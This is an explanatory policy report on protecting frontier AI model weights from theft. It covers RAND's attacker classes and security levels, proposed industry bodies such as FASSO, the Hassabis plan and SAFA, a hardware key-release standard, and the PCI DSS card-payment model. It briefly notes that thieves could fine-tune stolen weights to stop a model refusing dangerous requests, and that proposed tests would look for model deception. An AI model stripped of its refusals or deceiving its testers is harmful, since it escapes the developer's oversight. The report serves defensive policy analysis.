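# Whether industry-written security standards would actually protect frontier model weights

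## What would have to be protected, and from whom?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in a long series of steps, and uses the result to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text, and nearly all of the finished model's abilities are stored in them. A frontier developer, a company that builds models at or near the most capable level of the day, keeps the weights as a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer.

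Theft of model weights would deprive the developer of its most valuable asset. It could also harm people unconnected with the company if the stolen model is good enough at planning cyberattacks or designing weapons. One proposal is for AI companies to write a shared security standard, hire outside firms to check compliance, and penalise violators, much as Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks have done for payment data since 2004. Whether that would make theft less likely depends partly on what the thieves are after and how capable they are.

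### Why one copy is enough

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told US senators in April 2026 that a leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, so getting them out of a company is difficult but possible (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). A thief would then have the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

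The extra cost of using a stolen model is small by comparison. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the non-profit US research organisation RAND, identifies only two requirements besides the weights. The first is computing power to run the model, which the study puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The second is the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The architecture is much less information than the weights and harder to keep secret, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

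A developer that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Those controls don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, and the thief can also train the model further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but a copied weight file keeps working for whoever holds it, and every further copy works just as well. A better model will eventually make the stolen one less valuable, but won't disable it. By 2024, Nevo and colleagues knew of at least one leading model that had leaked permanently, and perhaps a second. They cite a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Security rules for weights therefore have to focus almost entirely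 on preventing theft.

### Why the weights cannot simply be locked away

If the file never had to be used, a developer could put it on a disconnected computer in a vault. But a model produces answers only while its weights are in the memory of the chips that do the calculating. RAND (2024) lists five environments in which a developer has to protect them:

- the data centre where training takes place;
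- the research environment, where staff test a trained model and fine-tune it, that is, train it further for some purpose;
- internal deployment, where the company's own employees use the model in their work;
- the public application programming interface, or API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model;
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself.

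The public API is hard to protect because it has to be online all the time and accept input from strangers. With on-premises deployment, the developer's own precautions are no longer enough, because the host's security matters just as much.

In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND researchers describe a design for facilities that run finished models in isolation, behind strict partitions and one-way data links. They think companies could build these facilities with proven technology, and they recommend them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facilities a poor fit for most ordinary customers.

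Less drastic measures are possible because few people who use a model need to read its weights. A developer can let staff and customers work through a narrow interface that returns answers but never the weights file. The file's size also helps. Copying two terabytes out of a building takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days if the hardware caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, which gives a security team time to notice. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless for legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

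### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Most discussion now uses terms from the 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 people, among them security staff at frontier developers, government specialists and experts on insider threats. It sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each giving the protection a system needs against the attack class with the same number. The last column below gives one typical measure for each level, taken from RAND's much longer lists.

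| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough resources for one operation | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, never on local devices |
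| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

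The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3. RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL3 up, the lists also draw on existing government rules, such as the US standard for sensitive information held by contractors and, at SL5, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material.

SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The most cyber-capable countries can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a frontier developer could face one without being any country's top priority.

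The definitions are also hedged. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of the corresponding class, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights* judged SL5 out of reach and said that protecting an internet-connected model from the strongest states might take around five years of development, probably with help from national security agencies.

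Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories that range from malicious code and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. Their experts rated how feasible each one would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic defences.

Tricking employees into giving access, known as social engineering, scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 from organised crime upwards. Bribery scores 1 for opportunistic professionals and 4 for syndicates and insiders (OC3). A ready supply of zero-days, software flaws the vendor has not yet discovered, scores 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4, the lower of the two state classes. Placing a recruit inside the company scores 1 for every class below the state agencies, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the most determined states. An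 armed break-in scores 4 for OC5. A standard written with criminals in mind could leave out planted recruits and armed break-ins and still look thorough.

Strong defenses against one route of theft do not make up for weak defenses against another. If a company protects its main store well but a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure server, a thief can steal that copy instead. The scope of an inspection, meaning the part of a company's systems that the inspector examines, is therefore unusually important for weights.

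The scores are rounded expert judgements and are most certain for the weaker attackers. Experts disagreed about states, whose operations often never become public. On the top two levels, some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Anyone drafting a standard against state-backed thieves has to take a side in that dispute with little public evidence to settle it.

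### Losses that securing the weights does not prevent

A competitor can gain a great deal without touching the weight file, for example by taking algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The same insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some insights can be explained in a short conversation. The paper lists 44 attack routes, six of them new, including shoulder surfing and the questioning of former employees.

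Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but they help with later models only through what that model reveals. A stolen training method can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Toner cites one such theft in 2023, when an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology.

The other loss is through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also distill those models by posing as ordinary customers. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in early 2026 that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In April the White House accused mainly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities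 from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a September advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Toner cautions that distillation supplies training data and lets a rival shorten or skip parts of its own development, but cannot deliver the original model whole, and that public information does not show how much Chinese developers owe to it. RAND's 2024 list includes distillation among the 38 routes, and its SL3 measures include a limit on queries from the same credentials. But the campaign Anthropic described averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, fewer than many legitimate customers would make. Stopping this kind of copying mostly means spotting fake customers, and a company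 could protect its weight files perfectly and still have its model distilled.

### From a list of measures to a working regime

A standard is a written set of requirements. An assessment is a comparison of a company's practices with those requirements, within a certain scope and at a certain time. Certification is the formal finding that the company passed, so a certified company met the standard at its last assessment but is not necessarily secure. Enforcement is what happens to companies that fall short.

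In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) studied how American rules work in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. They concluded that a compliance regime, a system for getting companies to follow security rules, has four essential parts. RAND's earlier five levels supply, at most, a draft of the first. RAND described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and meant them to inform security teams' decisions.

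A government, an industry body or a mixture of the two has to write the rules and run the system, with enough authority, expertise and staff to do it. NERC, the North American electricity industry's reliability organisation, ran a voluntary scheme for years, and some companies did not fully comply. NERC pushed for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress gave it the ability to penalise companies that did not comply.

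Security rules can be prescriptive, specifying the measures a company must take, or outcome-based, specifying the result and leaving the method open. They can also be risk-informed, requiring more of companies that face greater danger. Many regimes combine these approaches. Prescriptive rules are easier to check, but they can lead companies to tick boxes instead of improving security. Flexible rules suit varied companies better but make it easier for them to underinvest, so someone competent has to review each company's plan.

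Ways to verify compliance include visits by inspectors or accredited auditors, incident reports, self-certification, and automated scans for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues found self-certification insufficient on its own. The US Department of Defense once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing multifactor authentication and poorly protected information. The department later moved many contractors to independent assessments.

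Enforcement mechanisms include fines, the withdrawal of a licence or contract, and public disclosure of failures. Each changes a company's calculation of how much to spend on security.

In the cases that Mitch and colleagues examined, regimes with one of these parts missing or badly built got less compliance and had more frequent security gaps. The researchers had less evidence on security itself and could not say which kind of regime protects best, because there is little public data on how well the covered companies withstood attacks.

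## What industry-written standards for AI weights have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no industry body certifies how well AI companies protect their weights. The most complete design for such a body is hypothetical, one of four options in the 2025 study by Mitch and colleagues that identified the parts of a compliance regime. The plan with the most support from AI companies began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would mainly test models before release. Company policies, industry guidance and technical specifications also exist, but few are backed by outside inspection or penalties.

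### RAND's design for an industry body

RAND named its hypothetical body the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). AI developers would choose whether to join, but members would have to follow its security requirements, cooperate with audits and accept its rulings. RAND calls this arrangement "voluntary but binding".

Committees drawn from leading AI developers and the security profession would carry out most of the work, with government liaisons taking part without a vote. A standards committee would write the requirements and update them as threats change. A credentialing committee would accredit outside assessors and each company's compliance officers, and review their expertise and conduct. A compliance committee would read the assessors' findings and decide which developers to certify. If a developer disputed a finding, a neutral panel would hear the appeal.

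A developer would first register a model and submit technical specifications, security documents and a self-assessment of its compliance. Once FASSO accepted these, an outside assessor would audit the developer against the standard. The compliance committee would then grant the certificate or list what the developer had to fix, and FASSO would publish the result in a public registry. Certified developers would face periodic reassessments and would have to promptly report security incidents and significant changes to the model, either of which could trigger a new audit.

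The design does not specify how early in training a developer would have to register a model. This matters for theft because a half-trained model is already worth stealing and sits on the same servers as the finished ones.

RAND expects FASSO's requirements to be fairly prescriptive, since the companies writing them would know which measures are practical. The standard would offer alternatives to measures that are hard to fit to a company's systems. Many requirements would come from RAND's security levels and from SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls (protective measures) published by NIST, the US government's standards agency. The study doesn't specify which security level a certified developer should reach.

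A developer that fell out of compliance would get a deadline and a plan for correcting the problem, and assessors might return to check the repairs. If it still failed, FASSO could suspend or withdraw its certificate and publish a summary of the violations. There would be no fines, so the consortium would depend on peer pressure and reputation. Mitch and colleagues warn that it would have to be willing to expose members that fail, and that the prospect of exposure could deter companies from joining.

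### How RAND rates it against the alternatives

The same study describes SAFE-AI, a government regime that would require an act of Congress. An agency in the Commerce Department would set security rules for developers based on how much computation they use to train their models. It would inspect the larger developers, test their defences, and fine or suspend those that failed. The rules for the most powerful models would aim to defend against state-backed attackers, with targets around SL3 and SL4. In RAND's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem.

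RAND's procurement regime, SecureAI, would apply only to developers whose models federal agencies use. Security requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the data a model handles. Personnel records would require the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, and Secret or Top Secret material would require SL5. Accredited outside assessors would check compliance, and a developer that failed could lose its authorisation.

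Under the loosest option, companies would regulate themselves, with no compliance regime. The government would support them by developing technical standards, sharing intelligence, testing their systems with simulated attacks and helping to vet their staff.

| Option | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Lightness of the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government rules (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
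| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

FASSO scores low mostly because joining is voluntary. Developers compete hard and worry about foreign rivals, so a strict standard could deter them from joining, and the organisation would be tempted to weaken it. A company that never joined would risk only some damage to its reputation.

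Mitch and colleagues also give arguments for industry-written standards. Engineers at the companies may know which controls stop attacks at a reasonable cost, and a more difficult control isn't always better. Companies may take rules they helped write more seriously than rules imposed from outside, and an industry body could revise its standard faster than a regulator could.

The ratings are judgements about four hypothetical schemes, and RAND's researchers had no AI certification scheme to observe. The medium-low scores also depend on the assumption that a developer could refuse certification without losing much, which might be false if large customers insisted on certification. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Brundage lists government and corporate buyers, investors, lenders and insurers among the parties that could apply such pressure. Brundage would prefer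 a federal law with fines, combined with private pressure, so that a developer indifferent to one incentive still faces another.

### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) introduced it with an interview. In it, he asks the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street firms and licenses the people who work in them. Its members' fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

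The proposed body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the funding, which Hassabis thinks would have to be substantial because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

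The essay's security proposals are much less demanding. Frontier developers would be "encouraged" to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet key personnel, in a list that also includes publishing technical details of their models. The essay doesn't mention weight theft or specify who would check a company's defences.

The tests are the part that would become mandatory. At first, developers would voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, "formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis gives no date for this. A company that protects its weights poorly could still pass, because the tests cover what the model does.

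A check shortly before release also comes late, because by then the weights have existed for months in the training data centre and among the company's researchers. A model kept for internal use might never be checked. The tests would also cover models with openly published weights, for which theft is irrelevant, so the body could hardly require every developer to keep its weights secret.

Still, Hassabis's body would have money, technical staff and a network of outside auditors, all of which a security standard would need. The essay also says the framework could become stricter if the dangers grew. Developers could add a security standard later, but the proposal doesn't commit them to it.

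### From a supervised body to a private one

The industry and the Trump administration did not converge on a FINRA-style regulator, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged nine days after the essay appeared that they could soon do so. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

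Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. SAFA would write the rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and would decide what qualifies an outside auditor. Nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. Unlike FINRA, it would not have a government agency overseeing it.

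According to 李's *報道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account in Chinese of The Information's report, SAFA's standards would cover security as well as safety, developers would report security incidents in a common format, and SAFA would work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does, and have not settled who can join. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round. The standards would be voluntary, according to now 財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*.

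Any of these functions could help against theft, particularly certifying auditors and reporting security incidents. But the published accounts include no rules for protecting weights, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch.

Competitors have objected to letting a few large companies write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who gets to write them. His objection is weaker for weight security than for model testing, because requiring companies to secure their own weights does little to shut out rivals. The objection would matter more if certification were expensive and customers demanded it.

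### What developers can use now

Brundage argues that governing frontier AI requires standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. As of December 2026, most of the existing documents are standards.

| Document or body | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum best practices | A group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded | Nobody | No outside inspector |
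| Coalition for Secure AI standards | A coalition including Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and OpenAI | Nobody | No outside inspector |
| Companies' own security frameworks | Each developer | The developer, by its own promise and in some places by law | Mostly the developer, sometimes with hired testers |
| SL5 Standard | A specialist organisation preparing for SL5 | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| Weight Custody Manifest | OPAQUE, a security company | Developers and hosts that adopt it | Software that releases or withholds a key |
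| NIST's AI security overlays and profile | NIST, a US government agency | No AI developer, unless a contract or rule requires them | Nobody, unless a buyer or regulator does |

The Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI are the closest things to an existing industry body. Both promote secure development practices, and the coalition began work on open standards in 2024. Mitch and colleagues think either could grow into something like FASSO, but neither had the necessary scale in 2025. Brundage sees an advantage in an industry body such as the Forum because its practices could evolve with daily work at the companies. 李 quotes a less hopeful participant in the Forum's work, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

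Developers' own frameworks are more specific about what each company intends to do, but they differ widely. Mitch and colleagues reviewed those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and found that they draw on a mix of sources, including the NIST catalogue, RAND's security levels, guidance from the US National Security Agency, an international standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, a scheme under which accountants report on a service company's controls. Several of these sources cover general security management and contain few technical requirements for weights. Some developers also commission penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, but each company decides what to test and what to publish.

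The SL5 Standard, published in May 2026, addresses the hardest case, top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its first revision contains 43 controls and concentrates on measures that companies have to plan years ahead because they can't be added quickly, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and training an organisation to work under such security. It aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's 2024 estimate of about five years of development. Some requirements approximate what governments can do, and the standard says private companies may eventually need government help to meet them.

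OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, a related effort that the company supports. Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that outside parties can use to assess models, infrastructure and applications. Shared criteria would make different assessors' findings comparable, but they would not determine which companies had to undergo assessment.

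#### A standard that a machine enforces

The Weight Custody Manifest differs from the others because software carries out the check each time a model starts. It is meant for on-premises deployment, where the developer would otherwise rely only on its contract with the customer. OPAQUE, the company that wrote it, sells confidential computing, which runs software inside an isolated part of a chip so that the machine's operator can't look in.

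Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the procedure. The developer sends the weights encrypted and specifies the conditions for unlocking them. To run the model, the customer's machine requests a random, single-use challenge from a separate program called a key broker. The machine's processor, and if necessary its AI chip, produces a signed statement that ties the challenge to a measurement of the software running at that moment. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates behind them have not been revoked, and that the statement is fresh. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker releases the decryption key in a form that only that software can use. Otherwise, the weights stay encrypted. The developer can also withdraw access later.

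This is stronger than a yearly audit in one respect, because an unapproved machine gets no key at any time of the year. But the specification is only a preview for developers. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public version's 91 tests all use synthetic evidence and omit the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the program's logic works but provides no information about the customer's hardware.

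The scheme's main weakness is its signatures. If an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot tell the attacker's statements from real ones. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges the problem. The scheme would be least dependable against a customer with unlimited physical access and a state's resources. It also protects only the copies that a developer sends out under it, so stopping an intruder in the developer's own network would depend on other defences.

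### What general data-centre standards leave out

The main finding of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) is that most of the standards developers rely on were not designed for AI training. This gap analysis examined the most widely used security standards, including the NIST catalogue, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It considered a hypothetical data centre with one owner and one user, used to train frontier models. It found that many existing controls still apply there and should remain the foundation, but that several of the assumptions behind them do not hold.

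The standards don't define model weights or training runs as critical data, and they don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. An assessor who followed a general standard could treat the system that stores checkpoints as ordinary backup space, even though a thief could steal the whole model from it.

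Traffic between chips is another problem. Conventional defences concentrate on data entering and leaving a building, or divide the internal network into segments and inspect what passes between them. Training spreads one model over thousands of chips that exchange enormous amounts of data through specialised networks, which often have no point where a security tool could inspect the traffic. Monitoring that works in an office network may be unable to keep up. Staff who suspect an intrusion are also slower to act, because shutting down part of the system wastes expensive computing time.

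Attackers could also target the separate management systems that administrators use to start machines, update their built-in software and assign work to them. A break-in there can spread across a whole cluster of chips. The chips and network equipment are also a risk because each piece runs software that the buyer has to trust, and there are so few suppliers that a buyer has little power to demand better security. To protect against states, a data centre may also need shielding for the electromagnetic signals its equipment gives off, because a nearby spy can sometimes reconstruct data from them. General standards rarely require enough of this shielding outside classified facilities.

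Mitch and colleagues used a different method to find gaps. They checked whether 126 measures from RAND's lists for SL2 to SL4 appeared in five existing sets of rules, including the NIST catalogue and the payment card standard, PCI DSS. Several measures had no formal standard behind them, such as limits on how fast a system may send data out, monitoring of every interaction with the weights, and newer kinds of hardware protection. An industry body could therefore copy much of its rulebook from existing standards, but would have to write some of the parts most specific to weight theft.

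Both studies favor building on existing standards. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends an overlay, a document that adapts an established catalogue of controls to a particular setting and provides alternatives for controls that can't work there. It would start from NIST's controls for systems where a breach would do the most damage, then add strict access rules for checkpoints and isolation of the management network. NIST is already preparing overlays for AI systems and a Cyber AI Profile, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a matrix of AI controls. The foundation wants these extended to cover training infrastructure and state-backed attackers.

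It also calls for agreed terms for events such as weight theft and the sabotage of a training run. FASSO and SAFA would both rely on incident reports, and companies can't report consistently on events they define differently. The analysis leaves out data centres with several tenants and those that serve finished models to customers, so a standard based on it alone would miss some of the places where weights are most exposed.

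## How does the payment card security standard work?

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the closest working example of what RAND's hypothetical FASSO would do. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks own it, private firms check compliance with it, and no government agency runs it. It covers every company that handles card data, from airlines to corner shops.

### Why rival networks agreed on one standard

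A typical card payment involves the customer, the bank that issued the card, the merchant, and the acquiring bank, which processes the merchant's card payments. The card network connects the two banks and sets rules for both.

In the early 2000s, when thieves copied card numbers from a merchant's computers, most of the losses fell on other companies. The issuing bank usually refunded the customer and replaced the card, and an online shop that accepted a stolen number could lose the money for the sale. The merchant that had exposed the numbers often paid little, so it had little reason to spend more on security. Mitch and colleagues treat this as a weak-link problem, in which one careless company puts everyone else at risk. The card networks also had a commercial reason to reduce fraud, because people who fear it use their cards less.

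Visa had the Cardholder Information Security Program, Mastercard had Site Data Protection, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB had their own security programmes. A merchant that took several kinds of card could face several sets of rules for the same computers. In December 2004 the networks aligned their requirements and published them as version 1.0 of PCI DSS.

Two years later, the five networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. The Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) announced version 1.1 on the same day and explained how the Council and the networks would divide the work. The Council would write the standard. It would also approve assessors, and scan vendors that test internet-facing systems for known weaknesses, and all five networks would accept its approval. Each network would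 remain responsible for its own compliance programme. The Council still takes no part in enforcement, as Troy Leach, then its chief technology officer, told Goodspeed (2018) in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

Merchants, banks and equipment makers can join the Council as participating organisations, comment on drafts and elect members of a board of advisers. But the founding networks share the Council's ownership and governance equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members* page.

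The card networks therefore write rules mainly for other companies. When a new rule forces a retailer to replace its tills, the retailer pays, while the networks and their banks get most of the benefit of lower fraud. The networks have some reason for restraint, since they earn money only when merchants accept cards, but strict rules cost them much less than they cost a shop. Under FASSO or SAFA, AI developers would have to pay to comply with the rules they wrote. Mitch and colleagues describe PCI DSS as an industry enforcing its own standards, which obscures this difference.

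### What the standard requires

The PCI Security Standards Council published version 4.0.1 of its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* in 2024. That version was still current in June 2026, when the Council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. The standard has twelve main requirements in six groups, and each requirement is divided into detailed rules with matching tests.

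| Group | Requirements, in plain terms |
|---|---|
| Secure networks and systems | 1. Control traffic with firewalls and similar tools. 2. Give every system secure settings. |
| Protection of account data | 3. Protect stored data. 4. Encrypt card data sent over public networks. |
| Management of weaknesses | 5. Defend against malicious software. 6. Develop and maintain secure software. |
| Access control | 7. Limit access to people who need it. 8. Identify users and check their logins. 9. Restrict physical access. |
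| Monitoring and testing | 10. Record and monitor access. 11. Test security regularly. |
| Security policy | 12. Back all of this with policies and programmes. |

The standard lets a merchant with a business need store a card number if it makes the number unreadable, for example through encryption. The merchant may not keep a PIN, the card's security code or the full contents of its magnetic stripe after the payment is authorized, even in encrypted form. A merchant can therefore reduce its risk cheaply by holding less data. AI developers can likewise delete spare copies of weights, but they need at least one copy to run a model.

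Companies can meet most requirements in two ways. The first is the defined approach, in which the company does what the text prescribes and the assessor follows the published tests. Under this approach, a company that can't meet a requirement as written because of a documented technical or business constraint may use a compensating control, another measure that sufficiently reduces the risk. The assessor has to review it every year.

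Version 4.0 added the customised approach in 2022. It lets a company choose its own way of meeting a requirement's stated objective, though some requirements are excluded. The assessor then has to design tests for that solution. The Council intends it for companies with mature risk management because it takes more documentation and effort. The customised approach would suit AI developers, whose systems differ from ordinary corporate networks and from one another, but it would also make the result depend more on the assessor's skill.

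### What became binding in March 2025

Version 4.0 of the standard introduced 64 new requirements. Companies could treat 51 of them as good practice until 31 March 2025, when they became mandatory, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now Is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* (2024).

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes r2* (2022) lists the changes. Version 4.0 requires multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for all access to systems that hold card data. Earlier versions required it for administrators and remote logins. The minimum password length rose from seven characters to twelve where systems allow it. Companies must also use automated tools to review their security logs, and must notice and respond when an important security control stops working.

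Two other changes address theft from online checkouts. An attacker who adds a few lines of code to a payment page can copy card numbers as customers type them, even if the shop never stores them. Merchants must now manage every script that runs on the payment page in the customer's browser and have a mechanism that raises an alert if someone tampers with the page.

The previous version dated from May 2018, and almost seven years passed before all of its successor's rules applied. RAND lists multifactor authentication for staff accounts at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. Version 4.0 had required companies to install fixes for both critical and high-severity flaws within a month, but version 4.0.1 went back to requiring this only for critical flaws, according to Elliott Davis' *Hot off the press* (2024). The Council has to give thousands of companies time to adapt, whereas a body with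 a handful of AI developers as members could move faster.

### Who has to prove compliance, and how

According to Visa's *Compliance Validation*, every merchant has to follow the standard, but the proof Visa requires depends mainly on how many Visa payments the merchant handles in a year.

| Merchant level | Visa transactions a year | Main yearly check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | On-site assessment and a full Report on Compliance |
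| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire or on-site assessment |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in total for other merchants | Self-assessment questionnaire |

A Qualified Security Assessor, an outside firm approved by the Council, normally carries out the on-site assessment. Visa's *Data security compliance* also allows a level 1 merchant to use its own internal auditor if a company officer signs the report. The *Guide to PCI Compliance Merchant Levels* by SecurityMetrics, an assessor firm, states that a level 2 merchant needs an on-site assessment unless it employs a certified internal assessor, in which case it can complete a questionnaire.

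Merchants at levels 1 to 3, and some at level 4, also need a scan every three months by an approved scan vendor. Version 4.0 extended these scans to online merchants that use the shortest questionnaire. The scans examine systems from the internet, so they can find an outdated web server but will not reveal a dishonest employee.

The networks can tighten or relax these duties. Mastercard may move any merchant to level 1 at its discretion, according to VikingCloud's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) Compliance and Cybersecurity Program* (2021). Visa excuses eligible US merchants from proving compliance if at least 75% of their transactions come from chip-enabled terminals or an approved encryption system. Mastercard widened a similar exemption in 2024, according to its *Semiannual PCI Newsletter* (2024). Both exemptions reward merchants for using technology that makes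 stolen data less useful to thieves.

Sorting merchants by size lets the card networks concentrate on a few companies. An older report, American Banker's *Visa Updates PCI Compliance Data*, counted about 1,252 US merchants with more than a million Visa transactions a year, and the level 1 merchants alone handled about half of all Visa transactions. The drawback is that most merchants assess themselves, and RAND found self-assessment insufficient on its own in other industries. An AI standard would cover so few companies that it could require outside assessment for all of them.

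### One retailer's year

Fernhill is an invented clothing chain with 80 shops and a website. Its three million Visa transactions a year put it at level 2. It has no certified internal assessor, so it hires an outside firm for the assessment.

In January, Fernhill works out the scope of its assessment, which includes systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems with unrestricted connections to them, and anything else that could affect their security, such as the server that checks staff logins. Since version 4.0 replaced the previous version in March 2024, companies have had to confirm their scope at least once a year.

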